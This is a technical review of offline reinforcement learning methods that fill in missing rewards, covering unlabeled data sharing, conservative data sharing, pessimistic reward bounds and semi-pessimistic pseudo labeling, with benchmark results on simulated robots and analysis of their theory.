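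Whichever states the policy visits, zero labels still never overestimate an action's reward. They also do little harm if the true rewards of the unlabeled transitions are low, since the labels are then nearly correct.

### Choosing which unlabeled data to use

Adding data can lower performance even when its rewards are correct. In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) started with 5,000 transitions of a simulated robot jumping expertly. They added more than 25 times as many transitions of the robot running forward and backward, with the correct rewards for jumping, and the jumping return fell from 1,575 to 885. A conservative learner stays close to its data, and most of the combined data did not show good jumping.

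Their remedy, conservative data sharing (CDS), adds a transition to a task's data only if its estimated Q-value is high enough. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the Q-values in the task's own data, and the estimates come from a conservative learner. To combine CDS with UDS, Yu and colleagues keep the zero labels but give each transition a weight between 0 and 1:

w(s,a) = σ( [ Q̂(s,a) − q ] / τ )

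Here q is the percentile, σ is the logistic function, and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. In the single-task experiments, q was the median for the labeled data. A transition at the median gets a weight of 0.5, and one 2τ below it gets about 0.12.

Two theorems describe an ideal weighting. Under Theorem 4.2, which accounts only for the reward bias, each state-action pair's share of the reweighted data should be proportional to √( d_L(s,a) · d^π(s,a) ), where d_L is the pair's share of the labeled data and d^π is the learned policy's occupancy. Pairs should therefore count most when they are both common in the labeled data and often visited by the learned policy. However, a weighting can also reduce this bias by making the behavior policy worse, since the bias is measured relative to that policy.

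Theorem 4.3 therefore brings in the behavior policy's return and the sampling error. The ideal shares p minimize

Σ [ C₁ · d^π(s,a) / √p(s,a) + C₂ · d_L(s,a) · d^π(s,a) / p(s,a) ]

The first term comes from the sampling error and the second from the reward bias. Both become large if the policy often visits a pair that is rare in the data. The second term alone gives the solution in Theorem 4.2. The first alone makes p proportional to (d^π)^(2/3), regardless of the labels.

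Neither theorem proves that CDS finds these shares. Computing them requires occupancies, which are hard to estimate from fixed data, so Yu and colleagues use CDS as an approximation that also favors data close to the learned policy. But CDS's Q-values come from the same zero labels, so a successful recording that never leads to any labeled reward will probably have low Q-values, and the method will give it little weight.

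### Results on simulated robots

Yu and colleagues ran experiments on the hopper, a one-legged robot, with datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. They combined 10,000 labeled transitions with about a million unlabeled ones, using recordings from expert, mediocre ("medium") and random policies. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The last column shows the score when all the added data had its true rewards.

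| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled only | UDS | UDS with CDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
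| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The two failures have different causes. With medium labeled data and random unlabeled data, UDS scored 9.9, against 28.7 for training on the labeled data alone. Using the true rewards for the unlabeled data would have raised the score to 38.9, so the zero rewards caused the drop. With expert labeled data and medium unlabeled data, true rewards gave almost the same poor score as zeros, so the added data itself was the cause. CDS fixed both failures but scored only slightly higher than training on the labeled data alone.

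The largest gains came from adding expert recordings, even though their labels were wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute them to a better behavior policy, because much of the combined data was now excellent. UDS needed a lot of expert data for this to work. With random labels, it scored 97.0 after adding a million expert transitions but only 10.0 after adding 10,000. True rewards gave 71.9 with the smaller set.

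In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. The labeled data was ten expert demonstrations, and the unlabeled data was a million transitions of the robot walking to other places. In the medium maze, UDS scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for training without the unlabeled data and 0.0 for a reward predictor. In the large maze, UDS scored 33.1, training without the unlabeled data scored 0.7, and the reward predictor scored 0.0. CDS raised the UDS score in the large maze to 47.1.

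These are the most impressive results for UDS, but they are weak evidence that wrong rewards are harmless. Most of the unlabeled walks probably never reached the goal, so zero was usually the correct label. In a related experiment that split the same kind of data among several goals, only 4.3 percent of the shared data reached the target in the medium maze and 1.6 percent in the large one. In the single-goal medium maze, labeling the data with true rewards gave a score of 83.1, almost the same as labeling it with zeros.

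The reward predictor's disadvantage also depended on the number of labels. For the hopper with expert labels and medium unlabeled data, it scored 51.7 with 10,000 labels and 96.7 with 20,000, while UDS scored 64.4 and 99.2. When the labels came from a random policy, UDS led by more than 10 points with either number of labels.

### Success with wrong labels

Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is a better test of wrong labels. Yu and colleagues used four tasks with a door and a drawer on the same table, and shared each task's data with the other three. On average, 59.5 percent of the shared data showed success at the task for which it was labeled with zero reward. The table gives all results as percentages.

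| Task | Shared data that succeeded | Own data only | Reward predictor | UDS | UDS with CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 47.4 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Close door | 99.2 | 4.0 | 99.3 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| Open drawer | 0.1 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
| Close drawer | 91.6 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Average | 59.5 | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 |

The results for individual tasks only partly support Yu and colleagues' view, based on the high average success of UDS, that it tolerates wrong labels. The zero labels were almost always correct for opening the drawer, where UDS gained most. They were almost always wrong for closing the door, where UDS succeeded 12.3 percent of the time and the predictor 99.3 percent. They were also mostly wrong for closing the drawer, but that task's own data was already sufficient. Opening the door is the only task where UDS gained a lot from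 data with many wrong labels.

Another experiment suggests that successful recordings are useful even when their labels are wrong. Yu and colleagues filtered the shared data so that 5, 50 or 90 percent of it showed the new task being done successfully. The average success rate of UDS was 21.4, 54.3 and 57.4 percent respectively, even though more of the labels were wrong at each higher level. The success rate for closing the door was zero at all three levels.

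UDS can also fail when a task already has plenty of data. In a separate door-opening test with 152,000 labeled transitions of mixed quality, UDS never succeeded. Training on the labeled data alone succeeded 14.8 percent of the time, and UDS with CDS succeeded 30.0 percent of the time. The door-opening result of 51.9 in the table, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±25.3, came from labeled data of the same type and size, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on details of training.

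On ten tasks in which a simulated arm lifted or placed objects using camera images, UDS succeeded 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent without sharing and 75.0 percent with CDS. On three tasks with a walking robot, UDS had a lower average return than training without sharing in the results Yu and colleagues report, 797 against 927, although they write that it did much better. Most of the loss was in jumping. Using true rewards instead of zeros gave an average of 781, so the zeros were not the main problem there either. CDS raised the average to 1,029.

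### Later uses, and zeros that are too high

Researchers have since used UDS in settings where zero is not the minimum reward. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to stop for pedestrians at a crossing partly or fully hidden by a parked vehicle. They gave a negative reward for driving fast toward a pedestrian. For the comparison with UDS, they replaced the rewards in 50 of 100 recorded episodes with zeros, which raised the reward for the dangerous moments in those episodes.

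The policies still did fairly well. With heavy pedestrian traffic and a fully hidden crossing, the best-performing setup reached the other side safely in 89 of 100 trials, against 91 with all of the generated rewards. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The counts were 38 and 42 with a second algorithm, and 89 and 91 with a third. The policies probably held up because Asodia and colleagues chose the 50 episodes at random. The labeled fraction was therefore about one half almost everywhere, so penalties and rewards shrank by about the same factor and UDS didn't need a valid lower bound.

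Setting an unknown reward to zero when the true reward is lower is more dangerous if the labels are not a random sample. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) used UDS to study which states are most worth labeling, and reports that setting unknown rewards to zero can work surprisingly well. In four simplified Atari games, fewer than 10 percent of states had a nonzero reward, so labeling only those produced the same dataset as labeling everything.

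Two of the small grid worlds that Chaudhari and colleagues tested contain large penalties. In one, the robot earns 1 at a goal, but six trap states end the episode with a reward of −100. Labeling a random 10 percent of states gave an average return of −46.9, while labeling the best set of the same size gave the maximum of 1. They found that the best sets include penalty states early, so that the policy learns to avoid them. This suggests that unlabeled traps had a reward of zero, which is 100 more than their true reward.

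Using the true minimum would make the bound valid but could still produce a bad policy. If every unlabeled step had a reward of −100, a ten-step route to the goal through unlabeled states would earn a total of about −1,000, while walking into a trap would earn −100 and end the episode. The learner would choose the trap, for the same reason that the delivery robot in the previous section switched itself off.

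By November 2026, some of the same researchers had stopped assigning the minimum reward to unlabeled data. Zhang and colleagues keep the labels they obtain, fit a reward model to them, and give unlabeled transitions a cautious estimate from that model instead of zero.

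## Subtracting uncertainty from a learned reward

A learner can instead predict the missing rewards and subtract a margin for uncertainty. Hu and colleagues call their version Provable Data Sharing (PDS). Where there are hardly any labels, PDS uses a reward of zero, as UDS does.

### Building the bound

PDS assumes that the average reward is a linear function of known features:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ

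Here φ(s,a) is a vector of d known features with length at most 1, and θ is a vector of unknown weights. For the brain stimulator, the features might be the power of the neural signals in each band and the current's amplitude. If slowness also depends on something the features leave out, such as the time since the last dose of medication, the bound can fail no matter how many labels there are.

The method also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum r_max, and that whoever chooses which transitions to label does so without seeing their rewards. For example, if a clinic kept scores only from good days, the predictions would be too high, and the margin would not account for that.

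The first step is ridge regression on the N₀ labeled transitions, which finds the weights θ̂ that minimize

Σ (φᵀθ − r)² + ν‖θ‖²

The second term pulls the weights toward zero, which keeps the solution stable when there are few labels. The next step uses the matrix

Λ = νI + Σ φφᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the labeled transitions. This matrix measures how thoroughly the labels have tested each combination of features. Pessimistic value iteration uses a matrix of the same form, but sums over all recorded transitions, because it also has to learn where actions lead.

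The labels leave a range of plausible weights, which PDS describes with a confidence set:

{ θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ α² }

This is an ellipsoid centered on θ̂. It is narrow in directions that the labels have tested often and wide in the others. If α is large enough, the ellipsoid contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give to a state-action pair is φᵀθ̂ − α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Since rewards are never negative, PDS raises any negative result to zero:

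r_low(s,a) = max{ φᵀθ̂ − α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0 }

If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, this bound holds at every state-action pair at once, so PDS needs no Bonferroni correction. PDS then writes r_low into the dataset and runs a pessimistic value learner on all the transitions.

The simplest example is a lookup table, in which each state-action pair has its own feature. With ν = 1 and α = 1, the penalty at a pair with n labels is 1/√(1 + n).

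| Labels at the pair | Average recorded reward | Predicted reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.606 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pair with three labels has the highest average, but ridge regression shrinks its prediction to 0.6 and the penalty lowers it to 0.1. A learner choosing among these three actions would pick the one with 99 labels.

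An α of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but is too small for Hu and colleagues' theorem, which uses α = 2r_max√(d log(2dN₀/δ)). With ten pairs, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.05, each pair would need nearly 590 labels before the penalty fell below 1, and until then every lower bound would be zero. With that many labels, a standard bound on each pair's average, with a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, would have a margin of only 0.07. The ellipsoid is so wide because it must cover every combination of the ten features, even though a lookup table doesn't need that coverage. A single confidence set is more useful when a few features describe a very large number of pairs.

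### One set of weights for all pairs

The closed-form bound takes the worst case separately at each state-action pair. Hu and colleagues' theorem covers the search that this bound replaces, which needs more computation. That search picks the single set of weights in the ellipsoid for which the pessimistic learner's estimate of the best achievable value is lowest.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose a route passes through 100 pairs, each with 99 labels and a predicted reward of 0.6, and α is again 1. The closed form subtracts 0.1 at each pair, so the total drops from 60 to 50. No single set of weights in the ellipsoid gives a total that low, because weights that lower one pair's reward by 0.1 must leave the other 99 at their predicted values. The lowest total within the ellipsoid is 59, which comes from lowering every pair's reward by 0.01.

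However, the weights that the search returns do not define a lower-bound reward. They may overestimate the reward of some pairs, because the search only guarantees that the best achievable value is not overestimated.

The theorem's reward-error term is the same for the closed form. If the confidence set holds, the gap at any pair is at most twice the penalty, and substituting this bound into the central inequality gives that term. The search has no advantage here because the proof also bounds the error pair by pair. The other part of the theorem needs a small change, because pessimistic value iteration assumes that rewards are linear in the features, and the penalized, clipped reward is not. A learner can avoid this problem by adding r_low to its estimate directly instead of fitting it together with the value of the next state.

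### More transitions, the same labels

Theorem 4.3 assumes that the transition probabilities are also linear in the known features. With N₀ labeled and N₁ unlabeled transitions, it states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

regret ≤ [ 2c·r_max / (1 − γ)² ] · √( d³ζ₁ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + [ 4r_max / (1 − γ) ] · √( d²ζ₂ / (N₀C₀) )

Here c is a constant, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are logarithmic factors. C₀ and C₁ measure how well the labeled and unlabeled data cover the best policy, with higher values meaning better coverage. In a lookup table, each is the inverse of the largest coverage ratio for that policy, so a ratio of 10 gives a C of 0.1.

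The first term is the error in predicting where actions lead, and the second is the error in predicting rewards. Unlabeled data affects only the first. Adding a million unlabeled transitions to 10,000 labeled ones, with the same coverage, shrinks the first term to about a tenth of its size, ignoring logarithms, and leaves the second unchanged. Halving the second would take 40,000 labels in total, with the same coverage. If the labeled data doesn't cover something that the best policy does, C₀ can be zero, and then no amount of unlabeled data gives a guarantee.

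The quality of the unlabeled data matters as much as its quantity, because only the product N₁C₁ counts. A million transitions with a C₁ of 0.001 are as useful as 10,000 with a C₁ of 0.1.

With unlimited unlabeled data that covers the best policy, the first term disappears and the guarantee becomes that of a linear bandit, in which a learner chooses once among options with known features and an unknown linear reward. To see why, suppose the transition rule is known exactly. One can then calculate how often a policy would visit each pair and add up the discounted features of those visits into a single vector ψ(π). The policy's return is ψ(π)ᵀθ. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a vector, and the only unknown is θ, about which unlabeled transitions contain no information.

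Other analyses separate the two errors similarly. Zhang and colleagues, who build on PDS, bound the base learner's error by a quantity that depends on the recorded transitions but not on which of them have labels. Zhu and colleagues find that the error in the reward estimate dominates the regret of their method, which also trains on unlabeled transitions.

Hu and colleagues measure the benefit of unlabeled data by dividing the regret bound with it by the regret bound without it. The ratio is roughly

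√( N₀C₀ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + 2(1 − γ) / (c√d)

The second part is the ratio that remains with unlimited unlabeled data. It is small when tasks are long or have many features, because the error about transitions then makes up most of the original bound. But the ratio compares two worst-case guarantees, and the actual regret may change much less. Adding data also never worsens the guarantee, because the theorem assumes a base learner that can ignore bad recordings. The practical learners in the experiments below are less able to do this.

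### Similarity in place of a feature list

PDS needs a list of features in which the reward is exactly linear, and few people could write such a list for robot control or medical treatment. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) replaces the list with a kernel, a function k(z,z′) that gives the similarity of two state-action pairs. Kernel ridge regression then predicts the reward at a new pair from the rewards of similar labeled pairs.

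The penalty keeps its form, because similarities alone are enough to compute it:

φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = [ k(z,z) − k_L(z)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ k_L(z) ] / ν

where k_L(z) lists the similarities between the new pair z and each labeled pair, and K contains the similarities among the labeled pairs. Suppose that all 99 labels are at one pair, that every pair has a similarity of 1 to itself, and that ν = α = 1. The penalty at the labeled pair is 0.1, just as in the lookup table. At a pair with a similarity of 0.9 it is already 0.45, and at a completely dissimilar pair it is 1. If the prediction at the labeled pair is 0.6, the lower bound there is 0.5, while the lower bound at the pair with a similarity of 0.9 is only about 0.1. Extra labels at the first pair hardly help the second, whose penalty can never fall below 0.44.

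Lai and colleagues use the closed-form bound in the algorithm they analyze. Their guarantee depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay instead of the number of features. When they decay fast, the kernel effectively represents only a few patterns, so fewer labels are enough.

Coverage is harder to guarantee with kernels, because common kernels correspond to infinitely many features and N recorded transitions can test at most N independent combinations of them. If the best policy visits infinitely many different state-action pairs, the coverage measure in Hu and colleagues' theorem is zero for any finite dataset. The user still has to choose a kernel that suits the reward. Lai and colleagues tested their method on a toy problem and on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Both are much simpler than the robot tasks Hu and colleagues used to test PDS.

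### Ten networks instead of a confidence set

For those robot tasks, Hu and colleagues replaced the linear model with ten neural networks, all trained to predict the labeled rewards. At each unlabeled transition, the networks' predictions have a mean μ(s,a) and a standard deviation σ(s,a). The basic estimate is

r_low(s,a) = max{ μ(s,a) − kσ(s,a), 0 }

where k sets the strength of the penalty. A simple alternative is to take the lowest of the ten predictions. If the predictions are normally distributed, this is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

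The final version starts from the lowest prediction and subtracts a further kσ, with k chosen automatically:

k = 25 · max( m_L − m_U, 0 ) / |m_L|

Here m_L and m_U are the mean predicted rewards in the labeled and unlabeled data. If m_L is 1 and m_U is 0.6, k is 10. If m_U is higher than m_L, k is zero and the estimate is the lowest prediction. Hu and colleagues base this rule on their observation that the amount of pessimism a task needs is proportional to the difference in mean rewards.

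If the networks overestimate the rewards in the unlabeled data, m_U rises and k falls, so the rule shrinks the penalty when it is most needed. The multiplier k also doesn't depend on the number of labels, so the penalty reflects that number only through σ.

Most of the theory no longer applies to this version, because the confidence set needs a linear reward with known features, and disagreement among networks can't replace that set. Ten networks trained on the same labels can agree on a wrong answer for inputs far from the labeled ones, in which case σ is small and the estimate can be too high. As a result, nobody can say with what probability r_low ≤ r holds.

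Hu and colleagues also used a different base learner, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids overrated actions by evaluating only actions that appear in the data. Its policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high Q-value for their state. IQL subtracts nothing for uncertainty about transitions, so the first term of the theorem doesn't apply either. Only the clipping at zero remains safe, provided the true rewards are never negative.

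### Scores for hopping and walking robots

Hu and colleagues tested PDS on the hopper and on the walker, a simulated two-legged robot. They used 50,000 labeled transitions and 100,000 to 600,000 unlabeled ones. All methods used IQL. The table shows scores on the D4RL scale, averaged over five runs with 100,000 unlabeled transitions.

| Robot | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | UDS | Reward predictor | PDS | True rewards |
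|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Medium | Medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS did better than both UDS and the predictor in five of these six settings. In four further settings with more medium-quality data, it came first in three and was 0.8 points behind the predictor in the fourth.

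Surprisingly, subtracting uncertainty beat the true rewards in nine of the ten settings and matched them in the other. A reward estimate can't contain more information about the task than the true reward does, so the improvement must come from how the base learner responds to the estimated rewards. The plain predictor also far outscored the true rewards when the labels were random and the unlabeled data was expert, so pessimism isn't the main reason in the most extreme cases. IQL gives some recorded actions more weight than others depending on the size of the differences in reward, and the predicted rewards may happen to increase the weight on the expert's actions. A policy trained on the true rewards is not an upper limit on performance in these experiments, and matching it doesn't mean that the reward estimates are accurate.

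On the hopper with expert labels and random unlabeled data, UDS scored 53.3 and PDS 42.7. Hu and colleagues note that UDS did well when the unlabeled data was poor. However, the ranking is uncertain because the PDS score had a standard deviation of 9.8, and PDS scored 61.5 in their second set of experiments on data with the same description. On the walker, PDS scored 39.5 in the first set and 77.6 in the second. With random labels and expert unlabeled data, the two sets of results differ by less than four points on either robot.

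In the second set of experiments, Hu and colleagues tested whether a better reward predictor would make the penalty unnecessary. They tried larger networks, shorter training and averaging over ten networks. The averaging test is the most informative because it separates the effect of using ten networks from that of subtracting their disagreement. On the walker with expert labels and random unlabeled data, the average of ten networks scored 18.9, compared with 77.6 for PDS. On the hopper, the average scored 39.4 and PDS scored 61.5. The best tuned predictor on this walker data scored 39.6, with training stopped after two passes through the data. When the labels were random and the unlabeled data was expert, tuning nearly closed the gap on the hopper, where the largest network scored 92.3 and PDS scored 93.8.

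Hu and colleagues also varied k by hand on the data that combined expert and random recordings. PDS is essentially a reward predictor when k is zero and turns into UDS as k grows without limit, so the scores for these two methods show roughly what happens at the ends of the range. On the hopper, going from no penalty to an unlimited one raises the score from 27.9 to 53.3 with expert labels but lowers it from 84.7 to 4.3 with random labels. No fixed k can suit both, which is the best argument for setting it automatically. Hu and colleagues report that PDS moved between the two methods as k changed and offered a better tradeoff than either.

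The learned state values varied most with the plain predictor, moderately with PDS and the true rewards, and least with UDS.

### Sharing data between tasks

On the four Meta-World tasks with a door and a drawer, PDS averaged 119.1, compared with 113.0 for the true rewards, 105.5 for the predictor, 57.2 for UDS and 52.4 for training without sharing. These are evidently total rewards per episode, not success percentages, since some are above 180. Nearly all of PDS's advantage over the predictor came from opening the drawer, where PDS scored 153.8 and the predictor 102.6. The predictor's results on that task had a spread of 40.2 between runs, compared with 0.4 for PDS. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within four points of each other. UDS scored zero at closing the door, as it often did in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

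In the medium AntMaze, Hu and colleagues split the data among three goals, either at random or by assigning each trajectory to the goal nearest its end point. The second method ("directed") makes each goal's labeled data less like the unlabeled data.

| Data | Split | UDS | Reward predictor | UDS with CDS | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Directed | 15.8 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Play | Random | 19.6 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
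| Diverse | Directed | 8.7 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Diverse | Random | 9.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 42.5 |

PDS clearly led only on the diverse data with the directed split. On the play data with a random split, it scored eight points below UDS with CDS. In three of the four settings, choosing which data to use helped about as much as better reward estimates. The two approaches could be combined, since CDS can weight transitions whatever rewards they have.

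### Why UDS scored 4.3 in one paper and 95.9 in another

UDS scored 4.3 on the hopper with random labeled data and expert unlabeled data in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 95.9 in Yu and colleagues', though the setups differ in several ways.

| | Hu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled random transitions | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Unlabeled expert transitions | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
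| Base learner | IQL | Conservative Q-Learning |
| Score with UDS | 4.3 | 95.9 |
| Score with true rewards | 40.1 | 102.8 |

The smaller amount of expert data explains only a little of the difference. Yu and colleagues also ran UDS with 100,000 expert transitions, the same number as Hu and colleagues, and it still scored 81.8. With true rewards and the same amount of data, Yu and colleagues got 96.3, much higher than Hu and colleagues got with true rewards.

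The fivefold difference in random data seems an unlikely cause too. Yu and colleagues drew half of every training batch from the labeled data, so half of the transitions their learner saw were random. Random transitions made up a third of Hu and colleagues' combined dataset, so unless they also balanced their batches, their learner saw a larger share of expert data than Yu and colleagues' did.

This leaves the base learner and its settings as the most likely cause. Under UDS, the random recordings keep their positive rewards while the expert recordings get zeros, so the random actions appear better in states that both contain, such as the hopper's starting position. IQL gives more weight to actions with higher Q-values, so its policy would tend to copy the random actions there and make the hopper fall before it reached the states that only the expert visited. Conservative Q-Learning raises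 the Q-values of all recorded actions, including the expert's, which may be enough to offset the zeros. Running both learners on the same data would show whether the choice of learner is the cause.

The reward predictor's ranking also changed between the two papers. In the medium AntMaze with play data split at random among three goals, Yu and colleagues report 26.5 for UDS and 3.8 for the predictor, while Hu and colleagues report 19.6 for UDS and 27.2 for the predictor. Much of the advantage that each paper finds for its own way of filling in rewards may therefore depend on the learner that trains on them.

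## Using unlabeled data to tighten the reward bound

PDS estimates the reward from labeled transitions alone and uses the unlabeled ones only to learn where actions lead. Zhu and colleagues also use the unlabeled transitions to estimate the reward, even though they contain no reward.

In related work on health records, the unlabeled data contains clues to the reward. Treatment outcomes often have to be carefully extracted from clinical notes, so they are available for only a few patients. *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2023) combines data from those patients with data from many others who have only surrogates of the outcome. The unlabeled seconds in the brain stimulation record contain only the neural signals and the amplitude, so any gain from using them has to come from something other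 than clues to the reward.

Zhu and colleagues call their approach semi-pessimistic because it is pessimistic about the reward but not about transitions. Their method, semi-pessimistic pseudo labeling (SPL), computes a lower-bound reward for every transition, replacing any recorded scores, and then runs an ordinary learner. For the stimulator, that learner is fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that refits the Q-function in repeated rounds.

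### Four steps to a lower bound

1. Train a flexible model m(s,a) to predict the reward from the labeled data. Zhu and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
2. On the labeled data, fit the forest's errors, r − m, by ordinary linear regression on a feature vector φ(s,a). This gives weights θ_L.
3. On the unlabeled data, fit the forest's predictions by linear regression on the same features. This gives weights θ_U.
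4. Add the two sets of weights to get the reward estimate, and subtract a multiple of its standard error.

With N₀ labeled and N₁ unlabeled transitions, the result is

r_low(s,a) = φᵀ(θ_L + θ_U) − z · √( φᵀΣ_Lφ / N₀ + φᵀΣ_Uφ / N₁ )

Σ_L and Σ_U are estimated from the scatter of the data around the two regressions, and z is a quantile of the normal distribution, equal to 1.96 at α = 0.05. This is the usual multiplier for a two-sided interval, so a lower bound that uses it should fail only 2.5 percent of the time if the assumptions hold.

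The simplest case has a single feature that equals 1 everywhere, so that each regression just takes an average. Suppose the forest's predictions average −2.30 over the 19,200 unlabeled seconds, and are too high by 0.10 on average over the 160 scored ones. The estimate is then −2.40. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the forest's errors one of 0.5, the standard error is

√( 0.25/160 + 0.75/19,200 ) ≈ 0.040

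The lower bound is therefore about −2.48. The average of the 160 scores alone has a standard error of 0.079, so its margin would be twice as wide. Matching the combined estimate's precision with scores alone would take about 624 of them.

Unlabeled data helps by showing how typical the scored seconds are. By chance, they may fall in stretches when the patient was doing unusually well. The forest's predictions would then be higher for those seconds than for the whole record, and the method corrects for the difference. Unlabeled data can remove this kind of sampling error, but the forest's own errors can only be measured where there are scores. Even unlimited unlabeled data would be worth no more than 640 scores here.

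The estimator is a version of one that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed for scientific measurement in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. With an image classifier, they needed 189 human-labeled images to show that more than 20 percent of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without it. The reduction was smaller in a study of income and health insurance, where they needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653.

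### When unlabeled data does not help

A poor predictor can make the margin wider. If the forest's predictions also had a standard deviation of 1 but were unrelated to the reward, the standard error in the example would be 0.112, which is 42 percent more than without the forest. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the correction from the predictions by a weight λ. At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the predictions, and at λ = 1, which Zhu and colleagues in effect always use, it uses them in full. With λ chosen from the data, as in *PPI++*, the estimate is essentially never worse than one from the labels alone.

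They instead assume that the forest is good enough. Write u for the part of the true average reward that the linear regression misses. In the simplest case, their condition is that

Var(e) < (2β₀ − β₀²) · Var(u)

where β₀ is the weight with which the forest's prediction follows the true reward and e is its remaining error. At β₀ = 1, the forest's error must be smaller than the linear model's.

If the reward is linear in the features, u is zero and the condition cannot hold, so unlabeled data tightens the bound only when the linear model is wrong. This agrees with the earlier result for PDS that unlabeled transitions contain no information about the weights of a linear reward.

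But when the linear model is wrong, the bound may be invalid. Zhu and colleagues say that it holds as long as linear regression approximates the true reward reasonably well, because the margin covers only the error in estimating the best linear fit. Suppose again that the only feature is the constant, and that the true reward is 1 at half of the pairs and 0 at the rest. Even if the forest predicts every reward exactly, the final regression averages those predictions, so the estimate is about 0.5 everywhere. Its margin is only 0.007, so the bound is far too high at the pairs where the reward is 0. Using the 160 labels alone would give a margin of 0.077, which is also too small.

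Zhu and colleagues use random Fourier features for the robot tasks. These are waves with random frequencies, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth curve. Using more features lowers the risk that the bound is invalid, but it also reduces how much the unlabeled data can tighten the bound.

Another problem is that the method trains the forest on the same labels it uses to measure the forest's errors, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a predictor trained on separate data. A forest's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. With fully grown trees, each fit to a random resample of the data, about 63 percent of the trees are trained on any given label and reproduce it exactly, so the measured errors are only about 37 percent as large as they would be on new data. A margin narrowed by the same factor would fail about 24 percent of the time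 instead of 2.5 percent.

A standard remedy uses every label for both training and measuring errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of the parts. They measure each model's errors on the part it hasn't seen and average the ten models' predictions on the unlabeled data. In estimates of Amazon deforestation from satellite images, this gave narrower intervals than setting some labels aside for training. SPL has no such step, though it would be easy to add.

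The estimator also needs the labeled and unlabeled data to come from the same distribution. That is plausible for the stimulator, whose scores arrive on a fixed schedule, although the standard theory also assumes independent samples, and successive seconds are not independent. It is a poor assumption when only the labeled data comes from experts. Suppose every expert transition earns 0.9 and the unlabeled ones earn 0.3 on average. A forest trained on the expert data predicts 0.9 everywhere. It makes no errors on the labeled data, so the method applies no correction and subtracts no margin, and the "lower bound" is 0.6 too high on average.

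Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for a difference between the labeled and unlabeled data by giving more weight to labeled examples of kinds that are more common in the unlabeled data. To do this, they must know how much more common each kind is, and they need labels for every kind. For example, if the only labeled data are expert demonstrations in which the robot never falls over, reweighting them provides no information about falls.

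### Semi-coverage

SPL's guarantee depends on a condition that Zhu and colleagues call semi-coverage. The labeled data must cover the best policy, and the labeled and unlabeled data together must cover every policy.

| Condition | Labeled data must cover | All data together must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | every policy | every policy |
| Semi-coverage | the best policy | every policy |
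| Coverage of the best policy | the best policy | the best policy |

Plain reward prediction needs labels with full coverage, but with a reward bound the labels need to cover only the best policy. The combined labeled and unlabeled data still needs full coverage, because the learner has no protection against overestimating the value of where an action leads. If a variant also penalizes uncertain transitions, the combined data needs to cover only the best policy.

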